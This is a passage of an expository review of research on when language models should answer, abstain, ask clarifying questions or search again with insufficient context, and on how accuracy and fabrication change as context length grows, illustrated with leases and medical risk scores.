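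Checking whether the search returned a document known to hold the answer takes less work than using a rater, but it can miss answers in documents that nobody had listed, especially when the search method is good. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested this check in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* on 858 turns of conversation with four search methods. Among the contexts that contained none of the listed documents, a language model judge still found the answer in 28 percent with the weakest search method and 72 percent with the strongest.

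To check whether the judge had been too generous, the researchers had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer from the same contexts. It was right 62 to 67 percent of the time with contexts from three of the search methods, compared with 1 percent when it had no documents. Similarly, the rent for a lease may also be stated in a schedule or a covering letter, so a check should look at what the text contains rather than which files were supplied.

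Kochergin and Konovalov also gave the judges documents from unrelated conversations. Two larger open models marked the answer as present in 0 and 4 percent of these cases, while four smaller ones did so in 7 to 31 percent. Giving a rater an unrelated document is an easy way to check whether it approves everything.

### What models from 2024 did with insufficient text

Joren and colleagues found that supplying text made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 percent of questions without text and 52 percent with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 18.6 percent, and GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4 to 31.2 percent.

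Users would want part of this fall, since the supplied text often contained the answer. Gemini's 100 percent comes from FreshQA, whose answers change over time, so abstaining without a source was sensible. Claude's 52 percent is harder to accept. The researchers do not say which dataset it comes from, and going by the accuracies in their appendix, Claude answered about half or more of the questions correctly on all three datasets when given text, which is too many for it to have also abstained on 52 percent.

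The clearest evidence that models answered when they should not have comes from the 115 cases that people labelled. In the 52 cases where the text was insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave wrong answers 40 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37 percent and GPT-4o 15 percent. In the 63 cases where it was sufficient, the rates fell to 14, 3 and 13 percent respectively, but better retrieval alone would not have removed these errors.

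In the three larger datasets, the leading models also answered 35 to 62 percent of the insufficient cases correctly. Joren and colleagues read through such answers and found several explanations:

- Some questions have few possible answers. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and so is a guess at which of two bands has more members.
- The text supplied part of a chain and the model knew the rest. In one case it listed the actresses in a television series but not their roles, and the model filled in the role.
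- The question was ambiguous and the model picked the intended reading.
- The answer was in the text but needed more cross-referencing than the rater managed, such as comparing the winners of three cycling races year by year.
- The rater, or the model that marked the answers, made a mistake.
- The model had learned the answer in training.

The researchers think learned knowledge accounts for most of these correct answers. It does not account for all of them, because many remained after the researchers removed the questions a model could answer without any text.

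### Answering selectively

A system that refuses every question with insufficient context also loses the answers the model would have gotten right. For example, if 55 of 100 questions lack sufficient context and the model would answer half of them correctly, refusing all 55 loses about 27 correct answers and prevents at most 28 wrong ones.

The number of correct answers lost to strict refusal depends heavily on the questions. In the human-labelled set, whose questions depended more on the context, the same three models got only 10 to 23 percent of the insufficient cases right. For a private lease the figure should be lower still, because no model has learned its break date, and a lucky guess doesn't help someone who has to rely on it. Strict refusal therefore makes sense for leases, but less so for a general question-answering service, where a correct answer from memory is still useful.

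To decide when a system should answer, Joren and colleagues combined FLAMe's label for whether the supplied text is sufficient with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. To get that estimate from openly available models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge them repeatedly. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they requested the two most likely answers with a probability for each. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, turns the label and the estimate into a single score. The system answers if the score reaches a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise.

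Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually raises selective accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If a threshold blocks 20 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, coverage falls to 70 percent and selective accuracy rises from 60 percent to 71 percent (50 out of 70). Whether that improvement justifies losing ten correct answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

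Adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence raised selective accuracy by up to 2 to 10 percent over confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was more than 10 percent for Gemma 2 27B when the threshold was strict, and more than 5 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70 percent coverage. Both figures come from the better points on the curves. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the label added nothing, and its weight in the fitted formula was zero. Gemma was right on only 18 percent of those questions, so its confidence already identified most of the errors.

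### Training a model to abstain

It would be simpler if the model itself learned not to answer when the supplied text is insufficient. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples from each of two datasets. In one version, they changed the answer to "I don't know" in a random 20 percent of the examples. In another, they changed the same number of answers, but only in examples with insufficient context.

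Both versions abstained less often than the original model. On MuSiQue, abstentions fell from 11.8 percent to 1.2 percent with the random choice and 2.2 percent with the targeted one, while wrong answers rose from 59 to about 75 percent. HotpotQA showed the same pattern, with abstentions falling from 9.2 percent to 2 percent or less. The claim in the paper's introduction that fine-tuning can raise the abstention rate is true only in comparison with a third version, which was trained without any "I don't know" answers and never abstained.

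This was a small experiment with an unstable training run, so it doesn't rule out the approach. The researchers also kept whichever saved version of the model gave the most correct answers, which favours models that always answer. *GRACE* (2026), which trains abstention by reinforcement learning, describes another problem. If the sufficient examples contain no distractor passages, a model can learn to tell them from the insufficient ones by superficial patterns, without judging the evidence.

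Chen and colleagues' more basic objection is that rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones teaches a model which questions it can answer, rather than whether the passages in the prompt support an answer. The model may answer correctly from memory and be rewarded as though the text had supported it. The training also has to be repeated for every new model. A separate check avoids both problems, but it adds a step and introduces its own errors.

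### Refusing or searching again

Such mistakes can block questions that the text could answer. Chen and colleagues used RINSE to block questions before they reached 12 openly available models. On average, the share of insufficient cases that the models answered fell from 64 to 51 percent, but the share of sufficient cases they answered also fell, from 86 to 78 percent. *S2G-RAG* (2026) describes a judge trained to be more cautious. On HotpotQA, it passed only 6.4 percent of insufficient contexts but rejected 31.6 percent of sufficient ones.

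A false alarm does less harm if it leads to another search instead of a refusal. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that works this way. Three members of the original team have since helped to build the check into it. The check examines the retrieved passages together with a draft answer and reports what is missing. For example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system searches again for "rashes" or "adverse events".

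The system answered 90.1 percent of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even when it first had to choose the right one of four document collections. Google reports an improvement of up to 34 percent over ordinary retrieval on factuality datasets. That comparison covers the whole system, including its planning and rewriting of search queries, so it does not show how much the sufficiency check contributed.

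A second search helps only if there are other documents to search, such as a side letter or a later amendment to the lease. If the user has already supplied every document, the model has to tell the user that the break date isn't in them.

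## What models do when information is missing

Suppose the user attaches the lease and asks, "Can I afford this flat?" The lease sets the rent at £1,450 a month and requires the tenant to pay a service charge, but doesn't state the amount of the charge. The user hasn't mentioned a budget. The model can respond in four ways.

| Response | What the reply would look like |
| --- | --- |
| Answer without noticing the gap | Yes. At £1,450 a month, the flat is affordable. |
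| State an assumption and answer | Yes, assuming a budget of £1,600 a month and a service charge of no more than £100. |
| Ask | What is your monthly budget, and do you know the service charge? |
| Abstain | I can't tell. The lease doesn't give the service charge, and I don't know your budget. |

The first reply does the most harm because it looks just like an answer based on complete information. The others show that information is missing, although a reader in a hurry may miss an assumption.

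The question about the flat is underspecified but not ambiguous. An ambiguous question has more than one meaning, such as "What is the break date?" when nobody has defined the term. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that ambiguity is visible in the wording, whereas nothing in an underspecified request shows that information is missing. A model can fill the gap with a typical value and answer confidently.

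Other papers use these terms more loosely. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses "underspecified intent" for unclear questions and "underspecified context" for missing facts. In its example of a missing fact, a dog owner states the dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The paper also counts any reply that avoids a definite answer as abstention, including a request for clarification, so its abstention rates cover more than the last row of the table.

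### Why models tend to answer

Models guess when information is missing partly because developers train and select them by scores that reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

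Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, propose stating a confidence threshold in each test question and basing the penalty for wrong answers on it. With a threshold of *t*, a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. With an 80 percent chance, the average is 0.2 points, so it should answer.

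The same paper traces some errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will, after this stage, get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This part of the theory concerns learned knowledge, but the argument about scoring applies equally to facts missing from a prompt, because such scoring rewards guessing whatever the reason for the gap.

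It is an argument rather than an experiment, but some experimental results fit it. In the arithmetic test described earlier, a program that tuned the instructions to get correct answers mostly turned justified abstentions into wrong answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect of training in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a version from each training stage. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, such as those in mathematics, made the model less likely to abstain when it should.

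The full benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Increasing the Llama 3.1 models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained on these questions 24 percent less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems without saying so in their answers.

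These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date. The model that judged the replies agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time, so small differences in the rates could be due to judging errors.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a circuit, or group of connected internal features, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024. The circuit is active by default and makes the model reply that it lacks information. When a question names a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress the circuit and the model answers. For the unknown name Michael Batkin, the circuit stays active and the model declines. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

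The same error can occur without intervention when a name is familiar but the model knows nothing else about the person. How often this happens is unclear. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that its examples show only that a mechanism exists in certain contexts. The experiment also concerned people the model might remember, not documents. A familiar kind of document, such as a standard lease, might suppress the refusal circuit in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

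### When a missing fact can change the answer

A model that abstained whenever a fact was missing would also be of little use, because the missing fact doesn't always affect the answer. If the user's budget is £1,400 a month, the rent of £1,450 already exceeds it, whatever the service charge is. If the budget is £1,500, the answer depends on whether the service charge is more than £50.

In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) call a case determinable if no possible value of the missing facts would change the conclusion. This concept is close to sufficient context, but they apply it to medical scores, where arithmetic gives the correct label.

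One of these is CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older add one point each, and an earlier stroke or mini-stroke adds two. A total of two or more means high risk.

The lowest possible total is the score if every missing item gets zero points, and the highest is the score if every missing item gets full points. The case is determinable if the lowest total is at least 2 or the highest is below 2. Otherwise, the result depends on the missing facts.

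| Known facts | Missing facts | Lowest total | Highest total | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier stroke | Heart failure, blood pressure, age, diabetes | 2 | 6 | High risk |
| Aged 80, heart failure | Blood pressure, diabetes, stroke | 2 | 6 | High risk |
| High blood pressure, no heart failure, no diabetes | Age, stroke | 1 | 4 | Undecided |
| High blood pressure, no heart failure, no diabetes, aged 68 | Stroke | 1 | 3 | Undecided |
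| No high blood pressure, heart failure, diabetes or stroke | Age | 0 | 1 | Not high risk |

The number of known facts does not show whether there is enough information to decide a case, because one fact is enough in the first case while four of the five are not enough in the fourth.

### Models that count facts

Watanabe and colleagues tested whether models rely on that number anyway, a tendency they call factor coverage bias. They wrote eight pairs of short patient descriptions for each of 15 medical scores, 120 pairs in all. Both descriptions in a pair lacked the same number of facts, but only one was determinable, and the model had to pick it by replying with a single letter. The prompt named the score but did not explain its rules.

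The researchers then added text to one side of each pair without changing the correct choice. They added either a relevant fact that still left the undecidable case undecidable, such as the age of 68 in the table above, or irrelevant text in one of three lengths, such as a sentence about osteoarthritis in the patient's family. Making each of these four additions to each side gave eight new versions of the 120 original pairs, for a total of 1,080 pairs including the originals.

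The table shows error rates, where guessing would give 0.5. The irrelevant text here is as long as the relevant fact, about eight tokens.

| Model | Reasoning | No addition | Relevant fact added to undecidable case | Irrelevant text added to undecidable case | Irrelevant text added to decidable case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.342 | 0.525 | 0.267 | 0.475 |
| GPT-5.5 | Maximum | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
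| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.392 | 0.558 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 0.125 | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 0.342 | 0.492 | 0.183 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 0.100 | 0.242 | 0.108 | 0.208 |

Adding a relevant fact to the undecidable case made the models more likely to choose it, as though that fact had made it decidable. When the models answered without reasoning, they avoided whichever case contained irrelevant text, so errors fell when the text was in the undecidable case and rose when it was in the decidable one. This suggests that the bias comes from the relevance of the added fact and not from the extra length.

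Reasoning removed most of the errors and most of the effect of irrelevant text. The relevant fact still biased most models, but the evidence for GPT-5.5 is weak. At maximum reasoning, its error rate rose from 0.017 to 0.050, or from two errors to six in 120 pairs. Watanabe and colleagues measure the bias by comparing the error rates when the fact is added to each side, and for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, the uncertainty range for that difference includes zero.

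These results seem to conflict with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training in reasoning made models abstain less, but the two tests measure different things. To choose between two cases, a model only needs to recognise which one is decidable. To abstain, it must also withhold an answer, and the reasoning models in the earlier study often expressed doubt and then answered anyway. The models in the medical test are also newer.

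The descriptions averaged about 41 tokens and the longest addition averaged 127, so the test doesn't show what happens with a full lease. Models also didn't have to judge one case by itself, as they usually do. Still, missing information may be easier to overlook when a document contains nearly everything else, such as a lease that states the rent, deposit, term and notice period but not the service charge.

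The prompts did not tell the models how to check a case. Watanabe and colleagues report that examples of the procedure improved accuracy in their earlier work, and they expect such examples to reduce this bias too. For the flat, the user could ask the model to work out the lowest and highest plausible monthly cost before it answers.

### Noticing a gap and misjudging its size

A model that asks questions must choose which facts to request and decide when it has enough to answer. Huang and colleagues built MT-InfoSeek to test both. It contains 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In the main set-up, the model keeps asking for one fact at a time and getting a reply until it decides to answer.

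The benchmark measures the difficulty of most problems by the smallest number of facts that would always settle the answer. Suppose an animal can swim and must be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. Three facts are enough to tell all four apart: whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. If it is a shark, the question about gills settles the matter at once, but a turtle requires all three answers. (The paper gives the penguin as an animal that requires all three, but feathers alone would identify it.)

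A model can guess the right answer without having asked enough questions. In an existing set of medical questions, Qwen3-30B chose the right option 58 to 69 percent of the time from incomplete case descriptions, compared with 86 to 91 percent from complete ones. MT-InfoSeek therefore also records "final sufficiency". After the last question, a checker tests whether the facts collected leave only one possible answer. The model's own answer doesn't affect the result, so a model that guesses the right animal when two are still possible fails.

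Models classified only 0.6 percent of the underspecified logic problems as complete. But when asked how many facts they needed, they were right less than half the time on problems that required two or more. When the correct number was two, they underestimated it more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

Models were worse at naming the missing facts. No model picked the exact set in more than 40 percent of problems requiring two facts, or 20 percent of those requiring three, and telling them how many facts they needed helped only a little. Models then often stopped asking before they had enough information. The same models solved the logic problems when given the missing facts, so they failed at searching for information, not at the final reasoning.

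Models could usually recover from an unhelpful first question if their second was useful. On problems that required at least two facts, 12 of 14 models then got enough information at a rate at most five percentage points lower than when their first question was useful. On the harder logic problems, models that asked more questions also tended to get enough information more often.

The order of questions mattered in the medical problems, where one finding determines which test is relevant next. Models that asked in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers even when they collected every fact. In the logic and gene-regulation problems, asking across several turns often worked better than asking everything at once, but in some arithmetic problems, a limit of one question per turn led models to stop too early and guess.

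A clarifying question is therefore a good sign but not proof that the model has found the whole gap. If it asks for the budget and then answers without mentioning the service charge, the reply may still rest on a guess. The user can ask what else could change the answer. (The benchmark treats all questions as equally costly and always has a set of facts that settles the problem, neither of which is true of a real lease.)

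### Answering on an assumption

Research agents, which search for sources and write reports with citations, have more chances to go wrong because the user may see nothing until the report is finished. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these agents on requests with important details removed.

One study examined what people leave out of requests by comparing first and final versions from three junior researchers. In 176 pairs where the final version added information, 45 percent of the first versions lacked a limit such as a time or place, 37 percent lacked a precise term, and 33 percent lacked a preference about the answer. The team then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in three sets of research questions.

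The table gives the percentage of runs with each response when all three kinds of detail were missing, as a range across the question sets.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

In most runs, the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap. Scores for meeting the user's needs fell by 26 to 65 percent, depending on the agent and question set. Some loss is inevitable because the reports were scored against the original request, which the agent never saw. An agent can therefore lose points even when it reasonably interprets the question it received.

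Wen and colleagues checked the citations of two agents and found no significant change in the share that supported the agents' claims. In one example, the reference to tonsils was removed from a request about a drug for bleeding after tonsil removal. DR Tulu then wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A citation check would not catch this kind of error, because the sources can support every sentence of a report on the wrong subject.

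In three of the four conditions, report quality fell more when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice the gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse, because the requests that led to stated assumptions may have been harder to begin with. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice the gaps that leave the most doubt about what the user wants. A fair test would compare reports on the same request with and without a stated assumption.

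The scores also don't reflect the user's ability to correct a stated assumption. A tenant who reads "Assuming a service charge of £100" can correct the figure if they know the charge is £250. If an automated process keeps only the final yes or no, the assumption is lost, and the answer is no safer than one based on an unstated guess.

### Rewarding useful questions

If models guess because of how they are scored, a different scoring method might teach them to ask for clarification. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried this with CIGAsk, a training method for small models. Their main test uses questions about financial tables. In one, the user asks for an operating loss carryforward (a past loss that can reduce later tax) without giving the year, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. By the distinction above, this is closer to ambiguity, since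 the user has one of those two figures in mind.

A model trained with CIGAsk can ask questions of a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, before it answers. It receives a reward for its final answer and two other rewards.

The first rewards a useful question. A copy of the model that stays fixed during training estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward depends on the logarithm of their ratio. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1, which the method multiplies by 0.3. In the example, a general request for more context made the user repeat the question, and the model answered wrongly. Asking which period the user meant led to the right figure, 73,260.

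The second reward concerns when to ask for clarification. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, but gets no bonus for answering one directly.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on the financial questions. F1 here measures how much the words of the final answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

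| Version | F1 | Asked about ambiguous questions (%) | Asked about clear questions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers directly | 0.312 | 0 | 0 |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompt lets the model choose | 0.481 | 32.9 | 41.0 |
| Trained on examples only | 0.581 | 0 | 0 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for useful questions | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
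| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 |

Prompting alone failed on this model, which asked for clarification more often when questions were clear than when they were ambiguous. Both rewards improved the final answers, and the reward for when to ask accounts for most of the increase in clarifying questions about ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, and the simulated user always had a definite intent and gave relevant replies. The base model is small and dates from 2024, so the poor result for prompting may not apply to current models.

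### When a question is worth asking

Only about 16 percent of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If that share holds in use, then out of 1,000 requests the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 (26 percent) of the 840 clear ones. About three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

The reward makes this likely, because asking scores 0.6 points more than not asking on an ambiguous request and 0.3 less on a clear one. On its own, the reward therefore favours asking whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one in three. Li and colleagues advise developers to adjust the size of the reward for their own users. Multiplying all its values by the same factor would leave that threshold unchanged, but a larger penalty for needless questions would raise it.

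The right threshold for asking a question depends on how much burden the question imposes and how much harm a wrong answer would do. A user comparing flats loses a few seconds by confirming a budget. In medicine, as Watanabe and colleagues note, getting another fact may require an invasive test, and for an 80-year-old with heart failure, the CHADS2 result is high risk whatever further tests show. Asking too many questions can also make the answers worse, as happened on the financial tables with the version that always asked first.

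For most models, the larger risk is still answering when they shouldn't. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models seldom abstained on answerable questions, and that a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) describing when to abstain led models to abstain more often when they should, without many more mistaken abstentions. None of these studies tests a complete instruction for a lease, but their results suggest one: "Before you answer, list the missing facts that could change the conclusion. If there are none, answer. Otherwise, ask for those facts."

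Telling a model to ask for missing information works only if someone is there to reply. When a program processes a thousand leases overnight, the model should instead abstain and name the missing fact. The output format needs a place to record this, because a required field can force the model to give an answer. If the missing fact is the service charge, a person can then look it up for the flats where it would change the decision.

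## How much text to supply

A user who wants the break date from a lease could give the model a single clause, the whole lease, or the landlord's complete file, including old drafts, letters and leases for other flats. A single clause may omit an exception that changes the answer. The complete file contains every relevant fact, but also many dates that resemble the right one. All three usually fit in a million-token context window, so the choice depends on how a model's errors change as the text grows.

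### From 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

Roig, of the company Kamiwaza AI, measured this with the database-generated documents described earlier, using a method called RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating). Software builds each document from a template, without a language model, and a program marks the answers.

Besides single-document questions, the test includes aggregation questions, which require the model to count, add up or compare facts across documents, and probes, which ask about things that do not exist in the documents. Each model answered the questions eight times at each of four temperatures. (The temperature controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks the next token.)

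The table gives fabrication rates on the probes in percent, at whichever temperature suited each model best.

| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models tested | 35 | 26 | 11 |
| Lowest rate | 1.19 (GLM 4.5) | 3.19 (GLM 4.5) | 10.25 (Qwen3 Next 80B) |
| Models below 10 percent | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Median of the 11 models tested at all three lengths | 23.3 | 22.1 | 41.0 |

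At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested fabricated answers to more than 10 percent of the probes. GLM 4.5, the best model at both shorter lengths, was not among them, so the rise in the lowest rate from 1.19 to 10.25 percent compares two different models. The change within a single model could be much smaller or much larger. Qwen3 Next 80B and GLM 4.6 both fabricated 7.0 percent of the time at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 the first reached 10.3 percent and the second 69.5. The median rate for the 11 models hardly changed up to 128,000 tokens and then nearly doubled, so a test at a moderate length can understate how often models fabricate at longer ones.

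Overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Losses ranged from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the only model that improved got most questions wrong at both lengths.

Roig attributes much of this loss to fabrication, but the published figures suggest a smaller role. At each model's most accurate settings, fabrication rose by a median of 2.7 points across the 26 models and fell in seven of them. The probes make up about a third of the score, so a rise of that size would lower overall accuracy by only about one point.

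As the context grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from 93 to 61 percent on aggregation questions but only from 93 to 82 percent on questions about a single document. Aggregation scores fell further partly because longer contexts contain more documents, which gives the model more to count. Someone who needs one rent from one lease can therefore expect a smaller loss than the overall figures imply.

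Finding facts and avoiding fabrication are separate abilities, as the earlier results for Llama 3.1 70B show, and longer contexts can affect one much more than the other. Qwen3 4B's overall accuracy fell 28 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, but its lowest fabrication rate was 25 percent at 32,000 tokens, 30 percent at 128,000 and 26 percent at 200,000.

Long contexts also made some models repeat themselves until they reached the output limit. This happened most at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. With a 128,000-token context, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14 percent of its answers at temperature 0, but only 2 percent at temperature 1. Temperature 0 still gave the best accuracy in 60 percent of the configurations, usually by a small margin. It is therefore a reasonable first choice if the user checks for unfinished answers.

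These are open-weight models that were available in late 2025, some released in 2024. Roig chose each model's best temperature after seeing the results, so ordinary users would probably get somewhat worse rates. The documents come from templates, so many of the added ones presumably resemble the one with the answer.

### The same question in more text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to keep the question equally difficult while adding text. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 models. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models work better with short, selected passages. Chroma published its code but gives most of the results as charts without exact figures.

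Most of the tests hid one sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked the model about it. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the hidden sentence said the advice was to write every week. The researchers varied the length of the surrounding text and put the sentence in 11 positions. The sentence's position made no notable difference in this test.

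For each question, Chroma wrote eight versions of the hidden sentence, some close in meaning to the question and others less direct. The better models found even the less direct versions in short texts, but as the text grew, accuracy fell faster for these than for the close matches. For a question about the rent in a long lease, "the rent is £1,450 a month" should therefore be easier to find than "the sum in box 7 falls due on the first". Phrasing the question in the document's own terms may help, although Chroma varied the hidden sentences and not the questions.

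In another test, the researchers used four distractors: a college professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high school classmate, and advice the writer no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy and all four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer texts. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and two of the four appeared most often in the models' wrong answers.

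The Claude models tended to abstain when they were uncertain, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Both were mistakes, because the text contained the right answer. But for someone extracting rents, an abstention prompts a second look, whereas a wrong answer, such as the rent of the flat next door, may go unnoticed.

All 18 models did better at finding a hidden sentence when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order than when the text was coherent. This is surprising because the hidden sentence interrupts the argument of a coherent essay and might be expected to stand out more there. Chroma does not explain the result. It shows that two texts with the same words can differ in difficulty, but it does not justify shuffling a document such as a lease, because clauses in a lease refer to one another and the test needed only one self-contained sentence.

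Chroma also tested whether the hidden sentence is harder to find in text on its own topic. In the essays, models did better when the sentence was about a different subject, but in the scientific papers it made almost no difference. Two topics are too few to settle the question.

The test closest to ordinary use gave models either a full conversation history or an extract containing only the relevant parts. It used 306 questions from LongMemEval, a set of questions about long conversations between a user and an assistant. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens and the extracts about 300. All the models did considerably better with the extracts. Letting a model reason before answering improved its results with both, but the extracts still gave better results.

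The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they abstained on the full histories. In one case, the user asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, and Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. Mistaken abstentions like this made up some of the lost accuracy, and they would leave a user without an answer rather than with a false one. The researchers had removed 38 questions that were ambiguous or had no answer, so they could not measure whether the longer text made models invent missing facts.

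The extracts came from the dataset's labels, with manual corrections, so they always contained the answer. A real search sometimes misses it, so this was not a test of retrieval. The gap is the most a user could gain from perfect selection.

In a final test of output length, models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with one different word in it, such as "apples" among thousands of "apple". Errors increased with length, and some models produced words that were not in the input. Gemini models typically began doing this at around 500 to 750 words. Copying repeated words is an unusual task, but the results give some reason to ask for a few fields at a time instead of a complete transcription.

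### Up to a million tokens

Chroma's tests date from mid-2025, and most of the models had context windows much smaller than today's. In *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan tested 26 newer models at eight context lengths, from 8,000 to a million tokens. They measured seven abilities, including retrieval, question answering, understanding code and learning from examples in the prompt.

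ATLAS gives each ability one score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million. Each score is an average over all the lengths in its range, weighted by the distance between them, so about half of the million-token score depends on performance between 512,000 and a million tokens. If a model scores 80 up to 128,000 tokens and 60 up to a million, its performance at the longest lengths has therefore dropped below 60.

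Overall scores fell by 24.3 percent on average from the first range to the second. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5 percent, and GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost the most, 60.5 percent. Each overall score includes tests whose length did not change, so these figures understate the decline on the tests whose length did.

Scores fell most on retrieval and question answering, where several models lost more than 40 percent of their scores, and least on understanding code. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85 to 50 on retrieval but still scored 98 at learning from examples. GPT-5.2 fell from 88 to 47 on retrieval and from 75 to 31 on question answering. Both tests resemble extraction. In the retrieval test, the model must return one of several similar items from a long conversation. In the question-answering test, it must identify which passages in a large collection hold the evidence. A good result on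 a long coding task is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will find a clause.

Some of the decline occurred because the test software cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's context window. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of published scores, lists GPT-5.2's window as about 256,000 tokens, so the software must have removed most of the text from its longest inputs. Models with million-token windows declined less, and their results are better evidence of how length affects reading.

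*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses in a test meant to rule out prompt length as the reason agents get worse when they keep rewriting their notes. The models had to infer each puzzle's rule from a few examples, with hundreds or thousands of other puzzles added to the prompt as padding. The table gives the average percentage solved over ten runs.

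| Padding | Model | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without solutions (about 99,000 and 790,000 tokens) | GPT-5.5 | 44.2 | 42.0 | −2.2 |
| Without solutions (about 99,000 and 790,000 tokens) | GPT-5.4 | 28.2 | 24.6 | −3.6 |
| With solutions (about 251,000 and 733,000 tokens) | GPT-5.5 | 61.0 | 59.2 | −1.8 |
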